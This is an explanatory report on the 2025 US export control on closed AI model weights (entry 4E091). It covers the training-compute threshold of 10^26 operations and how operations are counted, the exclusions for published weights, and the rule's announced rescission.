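# The 2025 US export control on closed AI model weights and its rescission

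## Export-control basics and how model weights came to be listed

In January 2025 the United States put the weights of certain artificial intelligence (AI) models on its export control list for the first time. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added them as entry 4E091 in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), generally known as the Diffusion Rule. BIS is the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of civilian goods and of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. Entry 4E091 covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 mathematical operations. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO),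 which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes these events in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The announcement stopped enforcement but did not delete the entry, because a press release cannot amend a regulation.

### What model weights are

An AI model is a program that performs many mathematical operations on whatever a user enters. Its designers choose the operations and their arrangement, called the model's architecture, and write them in code. Most models are neural networks, in which a unit with two inputs x1 and x2, for example, computes w1·x1 + w2·x2, applies a fixed function to the result, and passes it to the next units. The multipliers w1 and w2 are called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Before training, their values are arbitrary, so the program runs but its output is meaningless.

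Training sets a model's weights to useful values. The developer feeds data through the model, and an algorithm measures the error in the output and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. After a very large number of these adjustments, the developer can store the resulting weights as a file. BIS regarded this file as the valuable part of a model because architectures and supporting code are often public, or can be reverse engineered with much less effort than a new training run would take. Anyone who has the weights, along with suitable code and hardware, can run the model without having paid to train it.

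Most users of commercial models never hold the weights. They type a request into an app, or their software sends one through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's servers run the model and return an answer. The developer can log requests, refuse them, close an account or withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machines. The holder of a copy can use it without limit, train it further, remove safeguards the developer trained into it, and pass it on. BIS built the Diffusion Rule around this difference. The rule controlled where the weights of the most advanced models could be stored, but placed no new restriction on foreign customers using the same models through apps and APIs.

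### How a US export control works

BIS issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). An exporter works through the regulations in a fixed order, first determining whether the item is "subject to the EAR", that is, within US jurisdiction. The law firm WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) lists four ways an item can meet this test: it is of US origin; it is exported from the United States; it is foreign-made but contains more than a minimal share of US content; or it is a foreign-made "direct product" of specified US technology or production equipment. The fourth, known as the foreign direct product rule, lets BIS regulate a sale between two foreign companies of a product made outside the United States. Some information, mainly published information, is not subject to the EAR even when it originates in the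 United States.

If the item is subject to the EAR, the exporter looks for its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) on the Commerce Control List. In 4E091, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, meaning information rather than equipment. In 3A090, which covers advanced chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. An item that matches no entry is classified as EAR99 and usually needs no license unless the destination, recipient or intended use is prohibited.

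The ECCN and the destination determine whether the exporter needs a license. Each entry lists one or more reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability, and the regulations specify the countries to which each reason applies. They sort countries into groups, such as Country Group D:5, which contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. If the rules require a license, the exporter checks for a license exception, which allows the export without an application if the transaction meets stated conditions. If no exception fits, the exporter applies to BIS, which reviews the case with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. The regulations often set a presumption for the review. A presumption of approval means the government grants the license unless it finds a reason not to, and a presumption of denial means it refuses unless the applicant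 persuades it otherwise.

"Export" has a wider meaning here than shipment through a port, and the EAR distinguish several kinds of transaction:

- An export is a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, by any means. Sending a file to a server in Ireland is an export.
- A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another, for example when a company in Ireland forwards the file to Brazil.
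- An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, such as a sale by one Brazilian firm to another.
- A deemed export takes place inside the United States, when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national. The regulations treat the release as an export to that person's country, so an American firm that shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in California has exported them to India. US permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

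Suppose a US company sells processors for AI data centers that were designed in the United States and have a "total processing performance" above 4,800, a score BIS calculates from a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. The EAR apply because the chips are of US origin, and the score puts them in entry 3A090.a. Before 2025, a sale to an ordinary Brazilian company needed no license, because the requirement covered only certain groups of countries and companies with headquarters or parents in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. The Diffusion Rule extended the requirement to the whole world. A German buyer with a German parent could still receive the chips under a new license exception, after certifying how it would use them. Another exception allowed the Brazilian company to receive a limited quantity each year, and other sales to it needed a license. Applications to sell to a Chinese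 company still faced a presumption of denial.

BIS made these changes through an interim final rule. US agencies ordinarily publish a proposal, collect comments and then issue a binding rule. An interim final rule is binding from the start, and the agency takes comments afterwards. *Understanding New Export Controls on Advanced Computer Components and AI Model Weights*, Today's General Counsel's digest of an analysis by lawyers at Sidley, describes this as essentially a choice to regulate first, without a proposed rule. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes that BIS was asking for comments before issuing a final rule.

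### From chips to weights

US export controls on AI began with hardware and later extended to model weights. In October 2022 BIS imposed license requirements on exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. It had concluded that the Chinese military and intelligence services would use advanced AI for planning and logistics, autonomous systems, radar and electronic warfare, and mass surveillance. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), by the American law firm Gibson Dunn, calls this a "chokepoint" strategy, in which the government controlled points in the supply chain where the United States and its allies held a large technical lead.

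BIS then widened the controls as gaps appeared. In October 2023 it revised the technical limits, extended the chip restrictions to more countries, and began to require licenses for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Chinese companies that could not import the chips could still rent time on them from data centers in third countries, and Gibson Dunn reports that they increasingly did so.

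A control on chips alone does not stop a company from training a model on rented chips abroad and sending only the weights home. The Diffusion Rule covered that transfer by applying the weights control to models trained abroad on chips under US jurisdiction. It also warned cloud providers about such customers. According to the regulatory text in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), from the online AI policy archive AGORA, a provider that helped a customer from outside a short list of allied countries train a covered model faced "a substantial risk" that the weights would later cross a border without the necessary license. The provider was to ask about the customer's export plans before that could happen.

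The export-control threshold of 10^26 operations came from President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. The order directed developers to report to the government on models trained with more operations than that, including on who held the weights and how the developer protected them. This reporting requirement did not restrict what a developer could do with the model. In May 2024 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was considering export controls on closed-source models and that officials might use the executive order's threshold to decide which models to cover. BIS adopted the threshold in the Diffusion Rule, released a week before President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. The export threshold survived the revocation because BIS had written it into its own regulations under ECRA.

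In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, published a report on models whose weights anyone can download. NTIA advised the government to build its capacity to gather evidence and act on it, and did not call for immediate restrictions. BIS cited the report when it excluded such models from the control, and described the exclusion as consistent with its general practice.

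### The reasons BIS gave

BIS justified controlling weights with two intelligence and security assessments from 2024. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had judged that AI models could aid advanced military applications, offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance, and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. The Department of Homeland Security had reached a similar view on the last point. BIS gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that supplies protocols and troubleshooting advice to someone who lacks the expertise. These were mostly forecasts. BIS wrote of what models would enable "as the capabilities of these models continue to improve", so its argument for acting in January 2025 depended on the need to have a control in place before the dangerous models existed.

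BIS also argued that sending an advanced model abroad, or the means of producing one, raises the chance that it will be stolen or diverted. It held that some risk remains even when the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country with good export controls of its own. For chips, it cited credible public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled hardware through foreign subsidiaries. For weights, it reasoned that the risk was greater than for chips because a thief can copy a file and send it anywhere in the world at once. BIS therefore required a license worldwide instead of only for China and a few other countries, since a copy stolen or diverted in a lightly regulated country would be no easier to recover than one sent directly to Beijing.

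BIS also saw reasons for restraint. ECRA directs it to tailor controls to core technologies that could pose a serious threat, and to preserve American technological leadership. BIS thought American developers might need to build large clusters of chips and store their models abroad to serve foreign customers well. It also thought foreign companies might find uses for AI, in fields such as medicine or education, that American companies would miss. A flat prohibition would have conflicted with both of ECRA's aims, so BIS chose a license requirement with exceptions.

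Another reason it gave was that a staged release of each generation of models would give the government time to learn what risks that generation posed, and developers time to work out safeguards, before the weights spread around the world. On this reasoning, a control that only delays the spread of a model can still be useful if the government or developers use the time for that work.

### The rule's three parts and its dates

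The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes a three-part strategy covering chips, model weights and security.

The rule's section on weights created 4E091 and required a license to send covered weights to any destination. A license exception exempted companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, as long as they stored the weights securely and kept them out of arms-embargoed countries and Macau. Recipients headquartered anywhere else faced a presumption of denial. BIS exempted published weights, and also the weights of closed models less powerful than the best published model.

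The chip part was much larger, and it divided the world into three groups. Companies based in the 18 allies could buy advanced chips with few formalities. The existing near-ban continued for arms-embargoed countries and Macau. Every other country received a quota for 2025 to 2027 of 790 million units of total processing performance, equal to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then a common processor for AI training. Vetted data-center operators could obtain chips outside the quota. BIS set the limits for vetted operators from the quota countries so that their clusters would stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind those needed to train the most advanced models.

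The controls on chips and model weights supported each other. A country without enough chips could not train its own frontier model, but it could have imported another developer's weights if they had not required a license. The weight control alone would have done little about a foreign developer that trained its own model and kept it at home.

The security part set conditions for the buildings that would house weights and large clusters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* mentions checks on ownership, personnel and supply chains, and compliance with FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the US government's security standard for cloud services. These conditions were important to the rule's design because they had to be met before a covered model could be stored outside the allied group.

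BIS released the rule on 13 January 2025, the day it took legal effect, and the Federal Register published it on 15 January. Exporters had 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply, and comments were due by the same date. Three of the security guidelines, including those governing stored weights, had a later compliance date of 15 January 2026. BIS said the delay would give companies time to study the rule and respond to it. The new license exceptions were available immediately to companies that could meet their terms. The presidency changed hands on 20 January, so the new administration would decide whether to enforce the control.

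## The controlled item and the threshold of 10^26 operations

The Bureau of Industry and Security controlled model weights through a single-line entry in the Commerce Control List, 4E091, which covered "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations.'" Technical notes under the entry defined "parameters" and "operations."

### Parameters and training

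BIS defined parameters as "any value learned during training" and gave network weights and biases as examples. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to the weighted sum of its inputs. Engineers sometimes use "weights" to mean only the multipliers, but BIS treated "parameters" and "model weights" as the same thing. Values that a developer chooses by hand, such as the number of layers, fall outside the definition because they are not learned.

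For models trained abroad, BIS stated that 4E091 still applies after fine-tuning or quantization. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer digits, which shrinks the file and lets the model run on cheaper hardware.

The word "trained" makes the classification depend on a file's history. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills about two terabytes whether its developer trained it for a week or for six months. Anyone who inspects the file can work out the parameter count, but not how much data the developer used to train the model. The exporter needs the training records to classify the file, and a customs officer or foreign buyer without them has to rely on the exporter's word.

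### Counting the operations

BIS counted the mathematical operations used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, and in any later training. It did not count collecting and curating the data. The operations a model performed to answer users after training did not count toward its own total either.

The technical notes derive a formula from a very simple model, a single layer with no biases in which each of I inputs connects to each of O outputs. The layer has N = I × O parameters. When a data point passes through, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error and takes another 4N operations. Training therefore takes 6N operations per data point, or 6ND for a data set of D points. In a language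 model, the data points are tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

Suppose a developer trains a dense model, one that uses every parameter to process every token, with 10^12 parameters on 1.7 × 10^13 tokens. The total is 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, so the weights fall under 4E091. With 1.6 × 10^13 tokens, the formula gives 9.6 × 10^25, just below the threshold. But 6ND is an approximation that omits the arithmetic language models use to compare the tokens in a passage with one another. BIS required a count of all relevant operations, so if the omitted work added 5 percent, the second model would reach 1.008 × 10^26 and need a license.

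Many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the model's parameters. If a model stores 10^12 parameters but uses 10^11 of them for each token, training it on 1.7 × 10^13 tokens takes about 1.02 × 10^25 operations. A dense model with the same file size would take ten times as many operations to train on the same number of tokens.

Training done after pre-training can push a model over the threshold. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and another 2 × 10^25 on teaching the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Neither stage reaches the threshold alone, but BIS counted them together, which puts the finished model over it at 1.1 × 10^26. The developer could have sent the pre-trained version abroad without a 4E091 license but would have needed one for the finished model. A company that trains one model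 across data centers in two countries could need a license partway through a run, once the copy it sends between them crosses the threshold.

BIS was less clear about how to count reinforcement learning. In this common form of later training, the model produces many attempts at a problem, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to favor the attempts that scored well. Producing the attempts can take more operations than adjusting the parameters. BIS asked for a count of the operations in "all steps" of later training, which seems to include the attempts, but it did not mention reinforcement learning in the notes.

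BIS did not specify a numerical precision for the 10^26 operations, so a training operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers. Chips process the less precise 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, so a developer who switched from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic on the same chips could reach the threshold in roughly half the time. By contrast, total processing performance, the score BIS uses for chips, multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers, so an 8-bit operation adds half as much as a 16-bit one.

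BIS also wanted the count made "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". This most naturally means that a developer counts the operations its training method requires, not the operations its machines actually performed. Developers short of memory often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. On this reading, the repeated calculations do not count. BIS gave no example, so an exporter near the threshold could not be sure this reading was correct.

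### Data written by another model

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. A count limited to the new model's own training would miss the computation behind that text. BIS dealt with this in a third technical note, which applies when more than 10 percent of a model's training operations involve unpublished data from a single data-generating model. The developer must then add the operations the data-generating model used to write the data. If that model's weights are unpublished too, the developer must also add the operations used to train it.

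Suppose a company trained a closed model, A, with 5 × 10^11 parameters, using 5 × 10^25 operations. The company has A generate 2 × 10^12 tokens of text and keeps the text private. It then uses 6 × 10^25 operations to train a new model, B, with 10^12 parameters, on 10^13 tokens, a fifth of which are A's text. Generating the text requires only forward passes, which take about 2 operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10^24 in total. Because A's text makes up more than 10 percent of B's training data and A's weights are closed, the company adds the operations used to train A, generate the text, and train B, which come to 1.12 × 10^26. B therefore falls under 4E091, although its own training used only three-fifths of the threshold.

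If A had supplied 9 percent of the training instead, the count for B would have stayed at 6 × 10^25. If A's weights had been public, the company would have added only the operations used to write the text, for a total of 6.2 × 10^25. A small change in the mixture of data could therefore nearly double the legal count without much effect on the model.

BIS treats different versions of one model as a single model, so a company could not stay under 10 percent by dividing the writing among several fine-tuned copies. If several closed models together supply more than 10 percent, the developer adds only the largest model's training operations and counts no operation twice. The note covers some cases of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

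### What BIS left off the list

Entry 4E091 does not cover a model's architecture, the code used to train it, the training data or the methods that make training efficient. A legal summary on Mondaq more cautiously describes architecture and ancillary code as "not necessarily covered" by the new classification. An exporter would still have to check the rest of the regulations, including the prohibitions on certain recipients and uses.

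BIS controlled hardware more broadly than model weights. In the same rule, it controlled advanced AI computers under 4A090, the software specially designed to develop or produce them under 4D090, and the related technical knowledge under 4E001. For models, it listed only the weights themselves. It reasoned that a hostile government with a model's architecture and code but not its weights could not use the model, and could not train its own weights without thousands of advanced chips.

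That reasoning depends on the chip controls and gives little weight to methods. BIS itself wrote that proprietary algorithmic advances had allowed developers of closed models to get more capability from the same computing resources. A document describing such an advance could help a rival train a stronger model on the chips it already had, but 4E091 would not have required a license to send that document.

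### Which models have crossed the line

According to the Mondaq summary, BIS did not believe in January 2025 that any existing model met the criteria, but it expected the most advanced models to reach the threshold soon. In the rule's preamble, BIS wrote that it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and described models at that scale as "the next generation".

xAI released Grok 3 and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, within weeks of the rule's publication and three months before exporters were due to comply. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing power, data and money used in AI, estimated that year that both models had passed 10^26 operations. It put xAI's Grok 4, released that July, at about 5 × 10^26. Epoch's *How Many AI Models Will Exceed Compute Thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than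 200 by 2030.

These figures are estimates because most leading developers do not publish how much computation they use. Outsiders can apply 6ND if they know the number of parameters and tokens, but developers of closed models usually keep those numbers secret too. The alternative is to estimate from the hardware. An Nvidia H100 can perform at most about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, and training runs often achieve around 40 percent of that. At that rate, 100,000 H100s running for 90 days would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. If the developer instead used 80,000 chips for 60 days at 30 percent, the total would be about 1.2 × 10^26. Using 8-bit arithmetic could double either figure.

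An error of that size could change whether a model estimated at 10^26 operations is above the threshold, but a model estimated at 5 × 10^26 would probably remain above it. The legal count can also differ from an outside estimate, because analysts generally count a model's own training but not the training of another closed model that generated some of its data.

### The case for counting computation

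BIS called computation "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It relied on research showing that performance depends largely on the number of parameters and the amounts of training data and computation. Researchers disagreed about whether to use extra computation for more parameters or more data, but BIS found general agreement that more computation improves performance "given a fixed model architecture".

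Computation also has practical advantages over a direct test of danger. A developer can calculate it from records it already keeps. Developers of advanced models can also calculate it before training starts, because they first set a compute budget, a fixed number of operations for the run. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make a similar case in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), arguing that computation is easy to quantify, hard to evade without much sacrifice and knowable in advance.

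Developers do not reach 10^26 operations by accident. On the assumptions used above, 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years. Renting enough of them to finish in a few months would take about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at two dollars an hour. A threshold at this level leaves out universities and small companies, which lack the money to cross it and the staff to handle export licensing. The drawback is that a company able to plan a run of 10^26 operations can just as easily stay under the threshold by planning one of 9.9 × 10^25.

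BIS gave two reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26 operations. Foreign companies already had models below 10^26, and copies of such models were stored around the world, so a control on them would have been ineffective. Government experts also expected models at 10^26 to make dangerous activities significantly easier, but BIS did not support this forecast by pointing to a measured jump in dangerous abilities at that scale.

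### Where computation and capability separate

The relationship between computation and performance changes quickly as training methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that pace continued, a model that needed 10^26 operations in January 2025 would need about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later, or about 3 × 10^25 at the slow end of the range. If the threshold in 4E091 stayed the same, a foreign buyer could then obtain equivalent weights without a license.

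On 20 January 2025, within days of the rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built on its earlier V3, and reported results close to those of OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek had trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters in use for each one. The usual formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. More computation would probably have made R1 stronger, but R1 shows that a model can be near the frontier on important tasks with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

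R1 and o1 are both reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. This moves some of the computation from training to use. A dense model with 10^11 parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce each token, so a 500-token answer takes 10^14 operations and a 50,000-token answer takes 10^16. The longer answer may solve a problem that the shorter one cannot, even though the weights and the number of training operations are the same for both.

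BIS's rule partly addressed this. The training that teaches a model to reason counts as later training, and the controls on chips limit how much computation a foreign holder can use to run the model. But the chip controls are much less effective against someone who needs only a few answers, such as a small group that wants help with one weapon, because getting those answers would not require a large cluster.

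Newer models can also use less training computation than the models they replace. In *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with fewer operations than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch attributed the decline to OpenAI getting better returns from additional post-training on a smaller model than from another very large pre-training run. It expected the decline to be temporary, because developers would eventually increase both kinds of training. Until then, a control based on training operations could apply to an older, weaker model and miss its successor. The rule on synthetic data would still cover successors for which a closed predecessor had generated more than a tenth of the material.

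Sara Hooker argued more broadly in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that fixed thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Her evidence is strong against a threshold that is never revised, but weaker against using computation at all, since the largest training runs still tend to produce the most capable models in any given year.

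### Revision and tests of capability

One remedy is to change the threshold regularly, which BIS could do through another interim final rule. BIS also wrote that it would consider better measures of capability as they became available. Gibson Dunn expected BIS to raise the threshold over time, and Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) says the rule suggests the same.

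Better training methods make it unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. If the purpose is to keep certain actors from getting a particular ability, such as competent help with a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as developers learn to produce that ability with less computation. Protecting a lead at the frontier would instead mean raising it as the frontier moves and older abilities become widely available. BIS wanted both, but its view that controls behind the frontier would be ineffective favors raising the threshold. The control would then stop covering an ability once enough foreign developers had it, however dangerous the ability was.

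California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025 also sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later training toward it. The Act requires a state agency to assess the definition every year from 2027 and recommend changes to the legislature. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model above 10^25 operations poses systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold on other grounds, including its capabilities.

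4E091 had a more limited capability test, which could exempt a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The model qualified if its training had used less computation than would be needed to match the best published model on a set of widely used benchmarks. Simpson Thacher notes that BIS planned to rely on opinions from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, to decide which models the entry covered. The test could only exempt models, so one trained with 5 × 10^25 operations stayed outside 4E091 even if government testers found it more dangerous than any model above the threshold.

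A list based entirely on capability would correct that, but it would need agreed tests. A model may do badly because the testers wrote poor instructions or gave it too little time, and do much better for someone more skilled. A government would also not want to publish the most informative tests for biological or cyber weapons, so exporters could not easily classify their own products.

Timing is less of an obstacle for export controls than for rules that apply before training, because a company exporting model weights has already trained the model and can test it first. Cloud providers are an exception, because BIS told them to ask about a customer's export plans before helping to train a covered model. At that point, a provider can estimate the size of the planned run from the number of chips and the length of the rental, but it cannot test the model.

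Heim and Koessler recommend using computation as a first filter to select models for closer examination, not as the sole basis for deciding what precautions a model needs. California's law and the AI Act are closer to that approach, because crossing their thresholds mainly brings duties to assess and report risks, whereas crossing the threshold in 4E091 could block an export altogether. An exporter whose model crossed the threshold but posed little danger would therefore have faced a much heavier burden under 4E091 than under those laws. A dangerous model just below the threshold would not have been examined under the entry.

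## Published weights and the threshold that rises with them

BIS attached three exclusions to 4E091, each of which depended on what developers had already published. It excluded published weights, closed models that took less training than would be needed to match the best published model, and closed models made by training a published one a little further. The effective threshold was therefore at least 10^26 operations, and a new publication could raise it without any action by BIS.

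### What counts as published

BIS applied the existing definition of "published" in section 734.7 of the EAR to weights. Under that section, technology or software is published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section's examples include documents in a public library, unlimited distribution at an open conference, and files on a website that anyone can visit. Information that is sold can still count as published, as long as anyone who wants to buy it can.

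The EAR does not cover published information, except for some encryption software and some files for making firearms, so anyone who shares published weights does not have to meet the conditions of a license exception. Gibson Dunn's summary of the rule lists open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, as the only exclusion or exception for recipients based outside the United States and the 18 allies.

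Some models described as open would not qualify for the exclusion, which, according to Mondaq, depends on the terms of a model's license. Meta, for example, lets users of its Llama models copy and share the weights, but requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. That term limits who may use the model more than who may receive the weights, so they would probably count as published. A developer that gives weights only to approved researchers, who promise not to share them, has not published them.

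A developer that sends its weights to a partner in Brazil a week before releasing them publicly could need a license, because the weights are still unpublished. It is less clear whether stolen weights count as published once a thief posts them on an open website. The public can then obtain them, and Section 734.7 does not mention leaks. But the rule's guidelines for approved data centers, reproduced by AGORA, exempt only "intentional publication".

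### Closed models behind the best published one

The rule did not control a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations if its total was still below "the number needed to train" a model as capable as the most advanced published one. It measured capability by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", which are standard tests of AI models.

An exporter would have to identify the published model with the best combined scores, work out how many operations it takes to produce a model that good, and compare that number with the operations used to produce its own model. The exporter's own scores are not part of the comparison, so a closed model could beat the best published one on every test and still qualify if its developer had used better methods and less computation.

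Law firms described the test more simply. Mondaq's summary treats the model with more training operations as the more powerful one. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, writes that closed models less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model are not controlled, even if they used more than 10^26 training operations. On the simplest reading, the number of operations "needed" is the number the published model's developer used.

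The word "needed" can be read in other ways, because developers differ in efficiency. Suppose the best published model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, but a more efficient developer could have matched it with 1.2 × 10^26. A closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would have used fewer than the published model did, but more than were strictly needed to match it.

An unusually efficient published model causes the opposite problem. Suppose a published model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train and performs as well as closed models that took 2 × 10^26. If the number needed is the 5 × 10^25 that the published model used, the exclusion frees no model above the threshold. 4E091 would still control a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, even if it were weaker than the published one. If the number needed is what ordinary methods require, the effective threshold rises to 2 ×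 10^26 and the same closed model is not controlled. The second reading fits the purpose of the exclusion better, since there is little point in restricting a closed model that is weaker than a public one.

The number of operations needed also falls as training methods improve. At the eight-month halving rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, a requirement of 2 × 10^26 operations would drop below 1.5 × 10^26 in a little over three months. If exporters had to estimate the number using current methods, a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations could be exported without a license in January but need one by May, unless someone had published a better model in the meantime.

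Exporters in doubt could classify a model themselves from the technical notes or ask BIS to confirm that it was outside the entry. But the paragraph on these requests refers to an "average" of benchmarks, while the note to the entry refers to an "aggregate", and neither names the benchmarks. Exporters could therefore choose different benchmarks and disagree about which published model was the most advanced.

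### Closed models built on published ones

Many companies start from a published model, train it further on their own data and keep the result private. The count of training operations for such a derivative includes those used to train the original. If a hospital adapted a published model of 2 × 10^26 operations to its medical records, its version would have a slightly higher count than the original. Without a separate exclusion, the hospital could need a license to send that version abroad, even though anyone could download nearly the same weights.

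BIS therefore excluded derivatives of published models if the further training was small. According to Mondaq, the limit was 10^25 operations or 10 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. It is unclear from Mondaq whether the 10 percent applies to the original model's training operations or the finished model's total. Elsewhere in the rule, BIS allowed approved data centers to fine-tune covered models by up to 25 percent, measured against "the original AI model". If BIS used the same approach here, the 10 percent would apply to the operations used to train the published model.

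Measuring the limit against the original model or against the total makes little difference. For a published model of 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit would be 2 × 10^25 by the first measure and about 2.2 × 10^25 by the second. The fixed allowance of 10^25 matters for smaller originals. A developer could add 8 × 10^24 operations to a published model of 9.5 × 10^25, for a total of 1.03 × 10^26, and the resulting model would still be outside the control.

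### One example through all three exclusions

Suppose the most advanced published model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and matching it would take the same number. The table shows three closed models that other developers might want to export. It measures the 10 percent against the published original, but using the total would give the same results.

| Closed model | Total training operations | Under 4E091? | Reason |
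|---|---|---|---|
| A, trained from scratch | 1.5 × 10^26 | No | It took fewer operations than the published model. |
| B, the published model plus 1.5 × 10^25 operations | 2.15 × 10^26 | No | The total is above 2 × 10^26, but the further training is below the limit of 2 × 10^25. |
| C, the published model plus 3 × 10^25 operations | 2.3 × 10^26 | Yes | Both the total and the further training are too high. |

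C's developer could still escape the control by publishing C. If C then became the most advanced published model, the effective threshold would rise to 2.3 × 10^26 operations, and another company's closed model of 2.2 × 10^26 would no longer need a license. Developers could also add up to 2.3 × 10^25 operations to C and keep the results private.

### Why BIS left published weights out

The exclusion of published weights followed BIS's usual practice for published information. BIS also knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a control would have covered no known model. It judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. Requiring a license to publish could also have led to a free-speech challenge, since at least one federal appeals court had held that source code is protected expression.

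In the 2024 report that BIS cited, NTIA proposed warning signs to help the government decide whether to act later. One was the abilities of the leading closed models, because open-weight models were likely to show similar abilities "within months or years".

This case for waiting depended on open-weight models remaining behind closed ones. But BIS wrote 4E091 so that if a developer published a model with dangerous new abilities, the exclusions would automatically free more closed models from control. BIS would have to issue a new rule to restrict publication.

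### Who could raise the threshold

Any developer in the world could raise the effective threshold without US approval. A Chinese company whose closed weights fell under US jurisdiction because of the chips it used could remove them from it by posting them online. If its model became the most advanced published one, American companies could then export, without a license, closed models that had previously needed one.

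Training a larger model than anyone has published is expensive, and the companies that publish the most models have the smallest budgets. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation in one year as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. Developers with less computation try to use it more efficiently, so a Chinese company is more likely to publish a strong model trained with few operations than a very large one. How that would affect the threshold depends on what "needed" means.

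An American developer could also publish one of its own models to free others from the export control. Suppose a company has a flagship model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, an older model trained with 2 × 10^26, and several specialized closed models trained with about 1.5 × 10^26. Publishing the older model could free the specialized ones for export while the flagship stayed under control. It would also free competitors' models of that size, and the company could no longer charge for exclusive access to the older model. The lost revenue probably deters publishing more than anything in the rule does.

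### The least recoverable release

Critics of the exclusion can point out that it permits the one kind of release that nobody can undo, since developers cannot withdraw weights after publishing them, as NTIA noted. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, adds that the spread and misuse of open-weight models are hard to track. By contrast, a developer that sends closed weights to a company in Brazil knows who has them and can set terms by contract.

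The rule required an approved data center to keep covered weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through any connection, so that nobody could gradually copy the model out. These guidelines did not prevent the developer from posting the same weights on the internet. A company that wanted to sell closed weights to customers outside the allied countries faced a presumption of denial, but the rule imposed no requirement on publishing the weights for everyone.

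Supporters of the exclusion can answer with a long-standing argument in export control, foreign availability. If buyers can get a comparable item from another country, a national control hurts domestic sellers without depriving buyers of anything. ECRA likewise states that unilateral controls are generally less effective on items widely available from foreign sources. The foreign supply of model weights is large. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI describes growing adoption of Chinese open-weight models around the world, including in the United States. Baidu, which had kept its models closed, has begun to publish the weights of some of its leading ones.

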